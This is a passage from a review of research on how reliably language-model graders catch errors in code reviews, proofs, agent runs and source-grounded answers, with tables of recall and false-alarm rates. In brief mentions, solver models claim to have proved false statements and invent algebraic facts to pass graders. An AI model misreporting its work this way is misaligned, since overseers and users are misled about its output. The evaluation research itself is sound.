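| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1–2.5 | 45.4% | 59.1% | 27.0% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.7–3.6 | 43.5% | 65.6% | 29.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.7–2.8 | 45.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.8–6.8 | 48.3% | 79.6% | 36.2% | 64.2% |

The most impressive result is in the last column, where Claude Opus 5 found almost two thirds of the bugs that had escaped the original human review. Averaged over both kinds of bug, recall within the top five comments rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, which was released about five months later.

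Some of that rise probably comes from making more comments. Claude Opus 5 makes nearly three times as many as Claude Opus 4.6, and the average share of bugs found by the first comment rose only from 36% to 42%. The extra comments may well be useful, since a change can contain several bugs and the known one may not be the most serious. But nobody scored the comments that did not match the known bug. The benchmark also has no bug-free changes, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate. In a loop, the generator would receive all six comments and might act on every one.

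Besides checking whether a review finds the known bug, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) calculates the share of comments that identify that bug or make another valid suggestion. This measure is more generous than precision as defined earlier, because a valid style tip counts as useful even if the code was correct. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports precision and recall for reviews that continue over several rounds of changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were fairly balanced on the two measures, while Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 flagged few issues and had consistently low recall.

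Results on open-source code may also overstate how well the reviewers perform. When Yang, He and colleagues ran the test on 800 changes from two large private codebases, performance fell by up to 25.5%. In the private set, 22.8% of bugs were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46.1% in the open-source set, but this difference explained only a fifth of the gap. The open-source fixes are public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

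*Beyond Consensus* (2025) measured both error rates on a related task and found much lower recall. The graders judged feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Even the best graders caught under 25% of the invalid feedback, though they wrongly rejected less than 4% of the valid feedback. If 80% of the feedback were valid, a grader exactly at those limits would pass about 92% of it, and a developer relying on the pass rate would think the generator much better than it is.

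Majority voting among several graders did little to solve this problem, since most of them missed errors in the same outputs. Letting a minority of graders veto an output worked better, but individual graders' low recall still limited the gain.

### What makes an error hard to find?

Models that are better at solving a problem are usually better at finding errors in solutions to it. Pandit and colleagues found that graders ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard mathematics. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning setting from low to high also increased its score (the harmonic mean H) from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments was almost no better than a single one.

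But a grader can miss an error it is capable of finding. Naik and colleagues looked at flawed proofs that gpt-oss-120B had accepted and found two common patterns. Sometimes the grader repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. In other cases it noticed a gap, supplied the missing argument itself and passed the proof without mentioning the repair, a mistake that human experts can also make.

The researchers then used a coding agent to search for more specific instructions. One prompt told the grader to look for small counterexamples to each lemma. Another made use of the grader's tendency to repair proofs by asking it to fix the proof and reject it if any step needed fixing. With twelve prompts combined, gpt-oss-120B found 137 of 140 known errors, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone.

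Rejecting a proof whenever any one of these prompts produces a complaint would reject too many correct proofs, because some of the prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of them. A second search produced a panel of twelve calls, which accepts a proof only if at least eight approve it. This panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%. The smaller model already had much of the necessary ability, but did not use it when given only a general request to check the proof.

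In the code-review study, reviewers were also more likely to find a bug if it was visible in the changed lines than if finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of finding a bug to 72%. Reviewers also found fewer bugs in larger changes. Most misses came after the reviewer had opened the faulty file. Across six frontier models, reviewers opened that file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

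An omission can be harder to notice than a false statement because there is no wrong sentence to find. In one solution from *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out, and the grader, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, approved the step. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found that model graders gave credit for unfinished solutions to maths problems, even though they had the reference answer. GPT-5.5 and a grader with only 8 billion parameters both erred mainly by giving too much credit.

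Stronger generators' errors are harder to catch. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all spotted mistakes most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, which got only 4 of 72 completely right. Mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro were the hardest to spot. Pandit's group cites the same pattern from *Variation in Verification* (2025), which studied generator strength in controlled experiments. An old benchmark full of weak models' mistakes can therefore overstate how well a grader will do with a current generator.

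A plausible explanation can also make a wrong output look right. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the change description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every AI reviewer endorsed it.

The problem is worse when the task itself contains the false claim. *Beyond Benchmarks* found that models asked to prove a false statement usually didn't notice it was false and claimed to have proved it. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that when solvers invented algebraic facts to "prove" a false statement, nearly every frontier grader gave them 0.9 out of 1. When a solver found a counterexample to another flawed problem, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview took off marks for dismissing the premise. A loop that pairs such a model with such a grader could return a false theorem with a passing grade.

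Finally, precision falls as errors become rarer, as it did for the strict grader in the earlier example. In *Hard2Verify*, where 42% of the steps are wrong, GPT-5's rates imply that 91% of the steps it flags are wrong. If the same rates held for a generator that got 5% of steps wrong, 42% of the steps GPT-5 flagged would be wrong.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Spring's tutorial justified model graders by claiming that evaluation is fundamentally easier than generation. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this holds across nine sets of problems, using 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each pair of generator and grader, the paper subtracts the generator's accuracy without a grader from the share of grader-accepted answers that were right. The difference is the most that resampling with that grader could raise accuracy.

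Sudoku puzzles are easier to check than to solve. Solving a hard puzzle can require a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes and comparing the grid with the given digits. Graders brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles with the same property and school mathematics than on questions that depend on knowledge.

Checking a factual answer is mostly no easier than producing one. To check the year in which a treaty was signed, a grader without access to documents has to know the year, just as the generator did. For this reason, Lu and colleagues found smaller gains from checking on questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge. Checking a product of two matrices also brought little advantage, since the obvious method is to multiply them again.

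*The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that checking facts still has some advantage, because recognising a name is easier than recalling it. A grader may recognise a fact that the generator learned but failed to produce, but only if the grader learned it too.

Checking an answer can take less work than finding one when a model has access to a search engine. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer and only 18 to check one, according to *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025). These counts don't measure how accurate the checks were, and a quick check can miss errors.

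Pandit's group found that models almost always judged a larger share of proof steps correctly as graders than they got right as generators. The group takes this as a sign that checking is easier, but the result shows only that the graders did better than they would have by approving every step. The grader's score is the share of steps it judges correctly, so a grader that approved everything would score exactly the generator's share of right steps.

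Some outputs are harder to check than to produce. A programmer or a model can often write a working login page quickly, but showing that it has no security holes may take a full audit, which is much more work than a grader does when it approves the page after one reading.

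## How many errors do graders find in long agent runs and research reports?

An agent can make mistakes that its final output doesn't show. A research agent might search for the wrong year in its fourth step, read twenty pages about that year and write a fluent report with working citations. To catch the mistake, a grader has to find that search query in a record that may be much longer than the report and compare it with the user's question.

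### Errors planted in research agents' work

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested graders on errors planted in research agents' trajectories and reports. They had a language model insert a single error into each, such as an invented citation, a search that repeats an earlier one, or a tool call that drops one of the user's conditions. The edit had to be small and plausible, and the rest of the text stayed the same. Two annotators then confirmed that the altered version contained the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major problem. The final set has 472 pairs of original and altered versions: 140 with an error in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the final report.

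Fourteen models scored the original and the altered version separately, using a rubric. A grader succeeded on a pair if it gave the original a higher average score. The table shows how often six of them succeeded:

| Grader | Reasoning errors | Tool-use errors | Report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
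| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The study's best results were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports, and no model came first in all three. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, did best on reasoning errors but succeeded on only about a quarter of the tool-use errors.

These figures count a tie as a failure, so they don't measure recall. Qwen3-32B never scored the original higher on the 140 reasoning pairs. A grader that guessed would sometimes do so by luck, so Qwen3-32B must have given both versions the same score nearly every time. It may have missed the errors, or noticed some and judged them too minor to lower the score. Either way, an error that doesn't lower the score can't trigger a retry in a loop with a pass mark.

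The easiest error to detect was the choice of a wrong tool. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 10 of the 11 pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 on 9, though that is a very small sample. Claims that the retrieved sources did not support were much harder, and the best grader succeeded on 51.9% of them, probably because a grader can see a wrong tool in one step but has to check the source to find an unsupported claim. In the reports, the best grader succeeded on 65.5% of the pairs with an incoherent passage, but on only 43.1% of those where the report left out part of the question or went off topic.

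Wang and colleagues also varied the instructions for some of the graders. All four models they compared graded reports better when they scored several rubric criteria instead of giving one overall score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, rose from 12.5% to 32.5%. The effect on trajectories was mixed. GPT-5.4 rose from 22.9% to 37.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 25.0% to 24.1%. Asking graders to write out their reasoning before scoring helped mainly when a strong model graded a report with a rubric. Wang and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle to follow a long trajectory and keep several criteria separate at the same time.

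Showing the grader one step at a time, together with the steps before it, helped more. With the rubric, GPT-5.4's score on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. But the experiment chose the altered step for the grader to check. In practice nobody knows which step is faulty, so the grader has to check them all, and its false alarms add up. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps will flag at least one step in 79% of faultless 30-step runs, if its mistakes are independent.

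Some errors also become clear only over the whole run. Graders that saw all of it were better at noticing when an agent kept summarising its results without changing its plan. They were worse when they had to pick the original out of a group that also contained four to seven altered versions, especially when the versions were trajectories. This is a problem for developers who want to run an agent several times and have a grader choose the best attempt.

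### Noticing an error and acting on it

A grader can detect an error without changing its verdict, and a developer can build a system that doesn't use the verdict. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe both problems in a study of their own company's food and drink ordering agent, as used by a coffee brand in Singapore.

A program generated test conversations with five to nine customer turns. A model graded each conversation pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could note suspected bugs. A release gate produced the final verdict. Human reviewers read the transcripts and tool calls to find out what had gone wrong.

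Zhang and colleagues report that reviewers found 9 recurring problems in one batch, of which the automated gate had caught 2. In another batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had flagged nothing. Many of the problems involved more than one turn. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in her cart, says she has just realised she is allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To handle this safely, the agent must check the items already in the cart for dairy. A grader that looks only at the tone of the last reply would miss a failure to do so.

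The logs show that the grader often did notice bugs. Across 220 conversations it wrote 125 bug notes, and 114 of them were about problems with the cart or order confirmation. The rubric had no category for either, so the grader filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice.

The right category would not have helped, because the gate did not use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule, so none of the 125 notes led to a failure. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded.

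The grader also missed some defects. It wrote no notes on the other 95 conversations, so any defects in them went unrecorded. Zhang and colleagues report that it caught almost none of the cases where the agent lost track of which order the customer was confirming. A stronger model, or one that can see the cart before and after each turn, might catch more of these. Neither would help with the defects the grader already detects, which require the developer to add the missing categories and connect the scores to the gate.

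Having the gate reject every conversation with a note would be a mistake, though. The grader wrote notes on 57% of the conversations. Two annotators independently checked a sample of 80 test conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a total of 16 different conversations, or 20%. If that share holds for the 220 conversations, at least 65% of the gate's rejections would be wrong. The annotators probably missed some defects, but nobody has checked how many of the notes were right.

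The samples are small, and the study covers one product and one brand. With only 9 recurring problems, the 95% confidence interval for the 22% recall runs from 6% to 55%. The 23 defects come from a single analyst's review, and the test conversations deliberately include many of the situations that the grader handles worst. The gate flagged nothing in the second batch (rounds 166 to 265), which includes all the rounds in the first batch (166 to 196). The two catches therefore probably came from an automatic log of low scores, not from the gate.

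### Are step-by-step complaints right?

Developers who want to act on a grader's notes need to know how often those notes are right. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) measured this for graders that check an agent one step at a time, on retail customer service and data-analysis tasks. For each step, the grader saw only what the agent had seen up to that point, then decided whether the step contained an error and explained why. Three professional data scientists, who could see the full trajectory, labelled each complaint as right, as pointing to the right step for a wrong or inadequate reason, or as a false alarm.

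Pisupati and colleagues report that their strongest grader identified a truly faulty step in about 88% of its complaints and also explained it correctly in about 65%. Their counts for both kinds of task combined give similar but slightly lower figures:

| Grader | Complaints | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
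| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

More reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B much more accurate. About a quarter of each grader's complaints identified a real error but explained it badly. A bad explanation can mislead the generator when it revises, as can a complaint about the wrong step of a proof.

The study doesn't measure recall, because the reviewers looked only at steps that a grader had flagged. But all three graders checked the same agents' runs, so their counts can be compared. GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning identified 362 faulty steps, about two thirds more than the 216 Qwen3-235B identified. Their precision is nearly the same, so a developer who measured only precision would miss this difference.

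The grader probably made more complaints because its instructions were to report any error, including an unnecessary or inefficient step. Such a complaint can be correct even if the agent completes the task perfectly.

Pisupati and colleagues also tested a grader in a loop where a customer-service agent got one retry after each criticised step. They gave the grader 20 earlier complaints as examples and ran all 115 tasks ten times for each set of examples. Only examples that reviewers had judged completely right raised the agent's success rate significantly, and the effect was small. The study compared these results with the same setup without examples, so it shows that good examples help a grader but doesn't show how much the grader helps the agent.

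### Letting the grader inspect the result

The graders in these three studies worked from a written record. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls such graders passive because they can't fetch missing evidence before they decide.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared graders with and without tools on 516 results from 155 tasks. For work with files, databases and office programs, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the computer's final state, then let the grader inspect it with tools. For search tasks, the grader could look things up on the web. Tools raised the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here out of 100) from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

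Most of GPT-5 mini's gain came from office programs. Its score rose by 31 points on slide presentations but by less than 2 on databases. Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 more turns to investigate helped on every kind of task where the researchers tried it. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning level from low to medium helped overall, but raising it again to high did not.

On the file and database runs, GPT-5 mini with tools scored barely higher than a grader that called every run a success would. Shi and colleagues chose these runs to be roughly balanced between successes and failures. With an exactly even split, such a grader would get an F1 of 66.7 for recognising successes, and GPT-5 mini got 67.5 and 67.3. The choice of model also matters, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the written record alone, better than GPT-5 mini with tools.

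### Estimating the true error rate

Even an imperfect grader can help to estimate how often an agent fails, provided that its recall and false-alarm rate are known. Suppose that a share π of all runs is wrong. With recall r and false-alarm rate f, the flagged share q is

```
q = π × r + (1 − π) × f
```

Solving for π gives

```
π = (q − f) / (r − f)
```

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

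If the grader from the earlier examples, with 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, flags 250 of 1,000 runs, the estimated true error rate is (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) = 30%. At that rate, 300 wrong runs would produce 180 correct flags and 700 right runs would produce 70 false alarms, which add up to the 250 flags. The formula estimates the number of wrong runs but doesn't identify which flags are false or which 120 wrong runs the grader missed.

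The estimate depends on the accuracy of both rates. If recall is really 50%, the same 250 flags imply an error rate of 37.5%. Errors in the rates matter more when the grader is weak, because the formula divides by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a gate that flags 10% of conversations and has 20% recall. Half of the conversations are defective if the gate never raises a false alarm, but the estimate drops to a third if it wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. They present these numbers only as an illustration, partly because nobody has measured their gate's false-alarm rate. Their recall figure also counts recurring problems, while the formula needs the share of defective conversations that the gate flags.

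When the grader flags nothing, q is zero and the formula gives −f/(r − f). For the example grader, that is an impossible error rate of −20%. If the false-alarm rate is zero, the estimate is zero, however many defects the reviewers found. The ordering agent's gate wasn't built to respond to quality problems, so its recall and false-alarm rate for them are both zero, and the formula becomes 0/0.

If a grader is known to have decent recall, a lack of flags can be informative. For example, if 10 of 100 runs were wrong, a grader with 60% recall would miss all ten about once in 10,000 times, assuming independent misses. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, a developer who doesn't know the grader's recall can't infer anything about the true error rate from a lack of flags.

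### The grader's errors change when the agent does

A developer might measure a grader's recall and false-alarm rate once and keep using them after each update to the agent. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, shows why this is risky. He took 35 public versions of a simple coding agent, most of which differ in the underlying model, and collected their fixes for the same 250 software problems. Three graders saw the problem description and the fix, but not the tests, and decided whether the fix worked. The project's tests provided the reference answer. Converted to recall and false-alarm rate, the results are:

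| Grader | Median recall | Recall across the 35 versions | Median false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 60% | 31% to 98% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 5% to 93% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 10% to 91% | 13% |

The same grader with the same prompt can catch nearly all of one version's bad fixes and less than a third of another's. Some of this range is noise, because the best versions produced few bad fixes. But there is also a clear pattern, with graders accepting a larger share of the bad fixes from better versions. On the same problems, the share of failed fixes they accepted was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the versions than for the weaker half. Li later found the same pattern in eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same problems. This agrees with the earlier finding that stronger generators' mistakes in mathematics are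 harder to spot.

Li could not establish the cause. It can't be that stronger agents describe their work more persuasively, because these graders never saw the descriptions. When he added the agent's closing message to randomly chosen prompts, the graders did not accept significantly more bad fixes. Tests that wrongly reject good fixes probably don't explain the pattern either. GPT-5.5, given the maintainers' own solution, disputed the test result for 41 of 175 failed fixes that most graders had accepted, but it did not do so more often for stronger agents. Human reviewers have not yet checked the fixes.

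The shift in recall can make the Rogan–Gladen correction less accurate than no correction. In the example above, the true error rate was 30% and the grader flagged 25%. Suppose an update lowers the true rate to 20%, but the remaining errors are subtler and recall falls from 60% to 40%. The grader now flags 16%. The raw flag rate has fallen by 9 percentage points, close to the true drop of 10. Correcting the new figure with the old recall and false-positive rate gives (0.16 − 0.10)/0.50 = 12%, an apparent drop of 18 points.

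The raw comparison does well here because two errors partly cancel. An imperfect grader makes the difference between two versions look smaller, while the drop in recall makes the new version look better than it is. The correction removes the first error but makes the second larger.

Li's data show the same problem on a larger scale. He used each of the three graders to compare 20 pairs of related versions, mostly successive releases. The uncorrected estimates of the difference between versions were off by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting them with the old version's rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 cases. The gap between recall and the false-alarm rate was typically only 0.19 to 0.38, depending on the grader, so the correction formula multiplied any shift in the rates by roughly three to five.

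Sometimes a grader's "error" is a disagreement about the standard. Li also had graders assess customer-service conversations by two older models. In the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a success rate 9 points higher than GPT-4o's, judged by the final state of the database, but GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. Claude routinely called a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbids but the database check doesn't cover. GPT-6 Sol mentioned this rule in almost a third of its rejections of Claude conversations that had passed the database check. A company that cares about the rule might prefer GPT-6 Sol's verdict, but it should decide whether the rule counts before measuring the grader's accuracy.

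Li recommends that developers compare two versions of an agent by choosing tasks at random and using tests or human review to establish the true result for both versions on each task. The grader's verdicts can then make the comparison slightly more precise. With 80 coding tasks, they narrowed the confidence interval by about 5%. Many teams instead keep a fixed set of labelled outputs and regrade it from time to time. This shows whether the grader has changed, but not whether a new version of the agent makes mistakes that the same grader misses.

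## What does a grader need to see?

A grader may need to see the source documents to catch an error in a reply. In one case, a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A grader that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same grader also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

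*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) takes this case from a collection of answers in which people had marked the errors. Even a very capable grader could not reliably catch the error from the reply alone, because the same reply would have been correct if the passages had contained no prices. Knowing what building work usually costs wouldn't help, since the reply's claim is about the passages.

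Kumar and two colleagues, who all work at a company called Hosho, connect this point to the theory of W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics. Ashby argued that a controller that senses only errors, not their causes, can at best partly succeed. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 specific predictions before running their experiments, but kept them in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check when they wrote them. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their numerical target and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions from the theory failed, so the study is more useful for its measurements than for its theory.

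### The same graders with and without the source

Three graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged 1,100 claims from eleven datasets. People had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a given document. The graders' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the document, which is not far above chance, and 77.5% to 79.5% with it.

This test was very hard without the document because the labels record whether the document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The small difference between graders is more informative. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored only 1.2 points higher without the document. With the document, Gemini scored highest of the three.

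For Gemini, the document cut the false-alarm rate from 43% to 15%. This drop and the balanced accuracies imply that recall rose from 58% to 74%.

A grader that can't see the source may also flag most sentences, right or wrong. On 632 sentences from news summaries, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones. Balanced accuracy rose from 56.5% to 76.9% because false alarms fell much more than recall did.

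This tendency makes recall on long answers hard to measure. On 400 answers with 562 marked errors, giving Gemini the source raised its recall from 65% to 91% when a small language model decided whether each complaint identified the marked error. When a complaint only had to quote text that overlapped with the error, recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it. The overlap rule favours graders without the source, because a grader that quotes most of an answer will overlap with nearly every error in it. Nobody checked the small model's decisions by hand, so the 26-point gain is less certain than the results on labelled claims.

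On some tasks, showing the grader the source helped little or not at all. Balanced accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.9% on dialogue and from 68.9% to 70.0% on summaries of long documents, and both gains could be noise. When the grader checked translations from English, seeing the English sentence lowered recall by 7 points for German and 11 points for Russian. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the English sentence draws the grader's attention to meaning and away from other mistakes.

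They also sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for the error lies. For example, a grader can spot a spelling mistake from the output alone, but usually needs the source to spot an invented price. Recall rose by 21 points on average when the evidence was entirely outside the output, and fell by 10 points when it was entirely inside.

### How much of the source is enough?

A grader can check a claim using a small part of the source. For 166 answers to questions about retrieved passages, researchers gave Gemini only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source. Gemini found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. Its false complaints rose slightly, from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer. When the researchers removed those sentences and kept the rest, Gemini still found 87.0% of the errors, but its false complaints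 nearly tripled.

Irrelevant text did little damage as long as the right document was there too. Adding two to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points. Replacing the right document with one from another question did much more harm:

| What the grader saw with the answer | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| A document from another question | 76.1% | 20.9 |
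| The right document | 92.3% | 7.5 |

The wrong document contains no evidence about these answers. It appears to increase recall because the grader flagged errors more often, and some of the extra flags happened to be correct. A retrieval system that fetches the wrong page could therefore make a grader look more thorough while making its reports worse.

Even with the right document, the grader made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer, which is a lot for a generator to act on. The number was high partly because Kumar and colleagues ran the grader three times and kept every complaint. Listing the types of requirement the answer had to meet in the prompt reduced false complaints. Numbering the source sentences and making the grader cite one for each complaint also helped, cutting false complaints from 3.4 to 2.9 per error-free answer while lowering recall by only half a point. Asking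 the grader to restate a long source before judging a summary made it less accurate, although the restatements were mostly faithful.

When the source is available, a simpler model can sometimes do the checking. The researchers also built a checker from a small entailment model, which doesn't write reports and only estimates whether one text follows from another. On 390 answers, it found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini, and made a quarter fewer false complaints. But it failed on summaries that paraphrase their source, flagging 92% of the correct ones.

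### When does a reference answer help?

Many developers already have a known good answer for each test question, so it is tempting to show the grader that answer and leave out the source. Whether this works depends on how many different answers would be acceptable. The table shows Gemini's balanced accuracy on the news summaries and on 500 pairs of right and wrong answers to factual questions:

| What the grader saw besides the output | News summaries | Factual questions |
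|---|---|---|
| No source and no reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Source | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Reference answer | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source and reference answer | 61.8% | 90.3% |

On the summaries, giving the grader only the reference summary did not help, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. The false-alarm rate rose from 31% with the article alone to 70% with both, close to the 85% for the reference alone. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a grader may treat a true sentence as unsupported because the reference leaves that fact out. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the grader relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article.

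A factual question usually has one right answer, which the reference supplies. Part of the reference's advantage is trivial, since a correct answer repeats it and the grader only has to notice the match. But the grader also caught 88% of wrong answers with the reference, compared with 85% with the source. Both results held in repeated runs, although each comes from one dataset and one grader.

References can mislead graders on factual questions too if the list of accepted answers is incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 26 answers that a dataset marked wrong but human annotators judged correct. Graders given only the reference answers scored these 26 answers at 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while graders given retrieved facts scored them at 0.65 to 0.78. In a larger sample from the same dataset, the researchers estimated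 that about 30% of the answers marked wrong were factually correct.

They therefore built a grader that accepts a match with the reference and otherwise uses evidence from Wikipedia. It searches with the question alone, so a wrong answer can't influence what it retrieves. On new questions, its average error (with right and wrong answers weighted equally) was 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best of eight conventional graders. All of the gain came from answers that the dataset had marked wrong. On answers marked correct, a simple comparison with the reference was more accurate, so retrieval may not be worthwhile when the references are complete and current.

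*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that a grader without a source or reference may penalise a valid approach just because it is unfamiliar. Kumar and colleagues may have seen a similar effect. To their surprise, Gemini wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers to the factual questions when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest that seeing the question led Gemini to form its own answer and reject anything different. The two prompts were also worded differently, which may explain part of the increase.

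According to Feng and colleagues, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) found that graders without a reference also tend to give wrong answers too much credit. A developer therefore can't assume that missing information will push errors in one direction and that a stricter or more lenient prompt will correct them.

### When the supplied material is wrong or incomplete

A grader may follow its own knowledge instead of the reference answer it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving 13 graders a false reference answer in place of the correct one. The graders were told to judge each answer against the reference, so they should have passed any answer that matched the false one.

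On science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Accuracy fell especially far on answers that matched the false reference, because the graders often rejected them. It barely changed when the false reference matched the grader's existing beliefs, so the graders could compare answers with a reference but relied on their own beliefs when the two conflicted.

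Newer reasoning models were much better at this. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. On the science questions, Qwen3 30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while its reasoning version fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. Worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem for the graders that failed. A shop with an unusual refund policy might have the same trouble if it uses a weak grader that expects the usual policy.

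Graders can also rely too heavily on the supplied material. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether graders detect that an answer cites an outdated document, using 48 internet standards that newer ones have replaced. The grader received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards, with any explicit mention of the replacement removed. In some versions, it also received a line from a record of which standards are still in force.

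With a correct record, the four graders caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. They also stopped objecting, mostly or entirely, to older documents that were still in force. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as current. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each grader caught:

| Grader | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
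|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini had nearly always recognised the replacement from the two abstracts, but one line from the record was enough to make it pass the answer. It missed many replacements even when the line was "no replacement recorded", which is literally true. In these cases the grader added almost nothing to the record, since a simple software lookup would catch every replacement the record contains.

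Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete restored most of the catches for three of the four graders, but it also brought back false alarms. With no record, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 older documents that were still in force. It flagged none with the authoritative record and 10 when the record was labelled unverified. Shah and colleagues conclude that the graders probably went back to judging from the texts, without weighing the record against them.

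The ranking of the graders is uncertain because the sample is small. In a pilot with a different set of missing entries, Claude missed only 1 of the 11 errors it had caught without the record. But in the main study, all four graders again caught fewer errors with a second random choice of missing entries, which shared half its items with the first. Developers should tell a grader when the record they give it may have gaps.

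### What happens when the generator acts on the reports?

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether uninformed reports make outputs worse. Two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, wrote 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 constraints on things like length, format and keywords. Each model then revised its own responses after a report from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama did the same for 300 factual questions and 300 arithmetic problems.

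Software checked whether the revisions met the constraints, and arithmetic answers were compared with an answer key. For factual questions, a program looked for the correct answer in the text and used an entailment model if it found no exact match. Gemini did not score the revisions.

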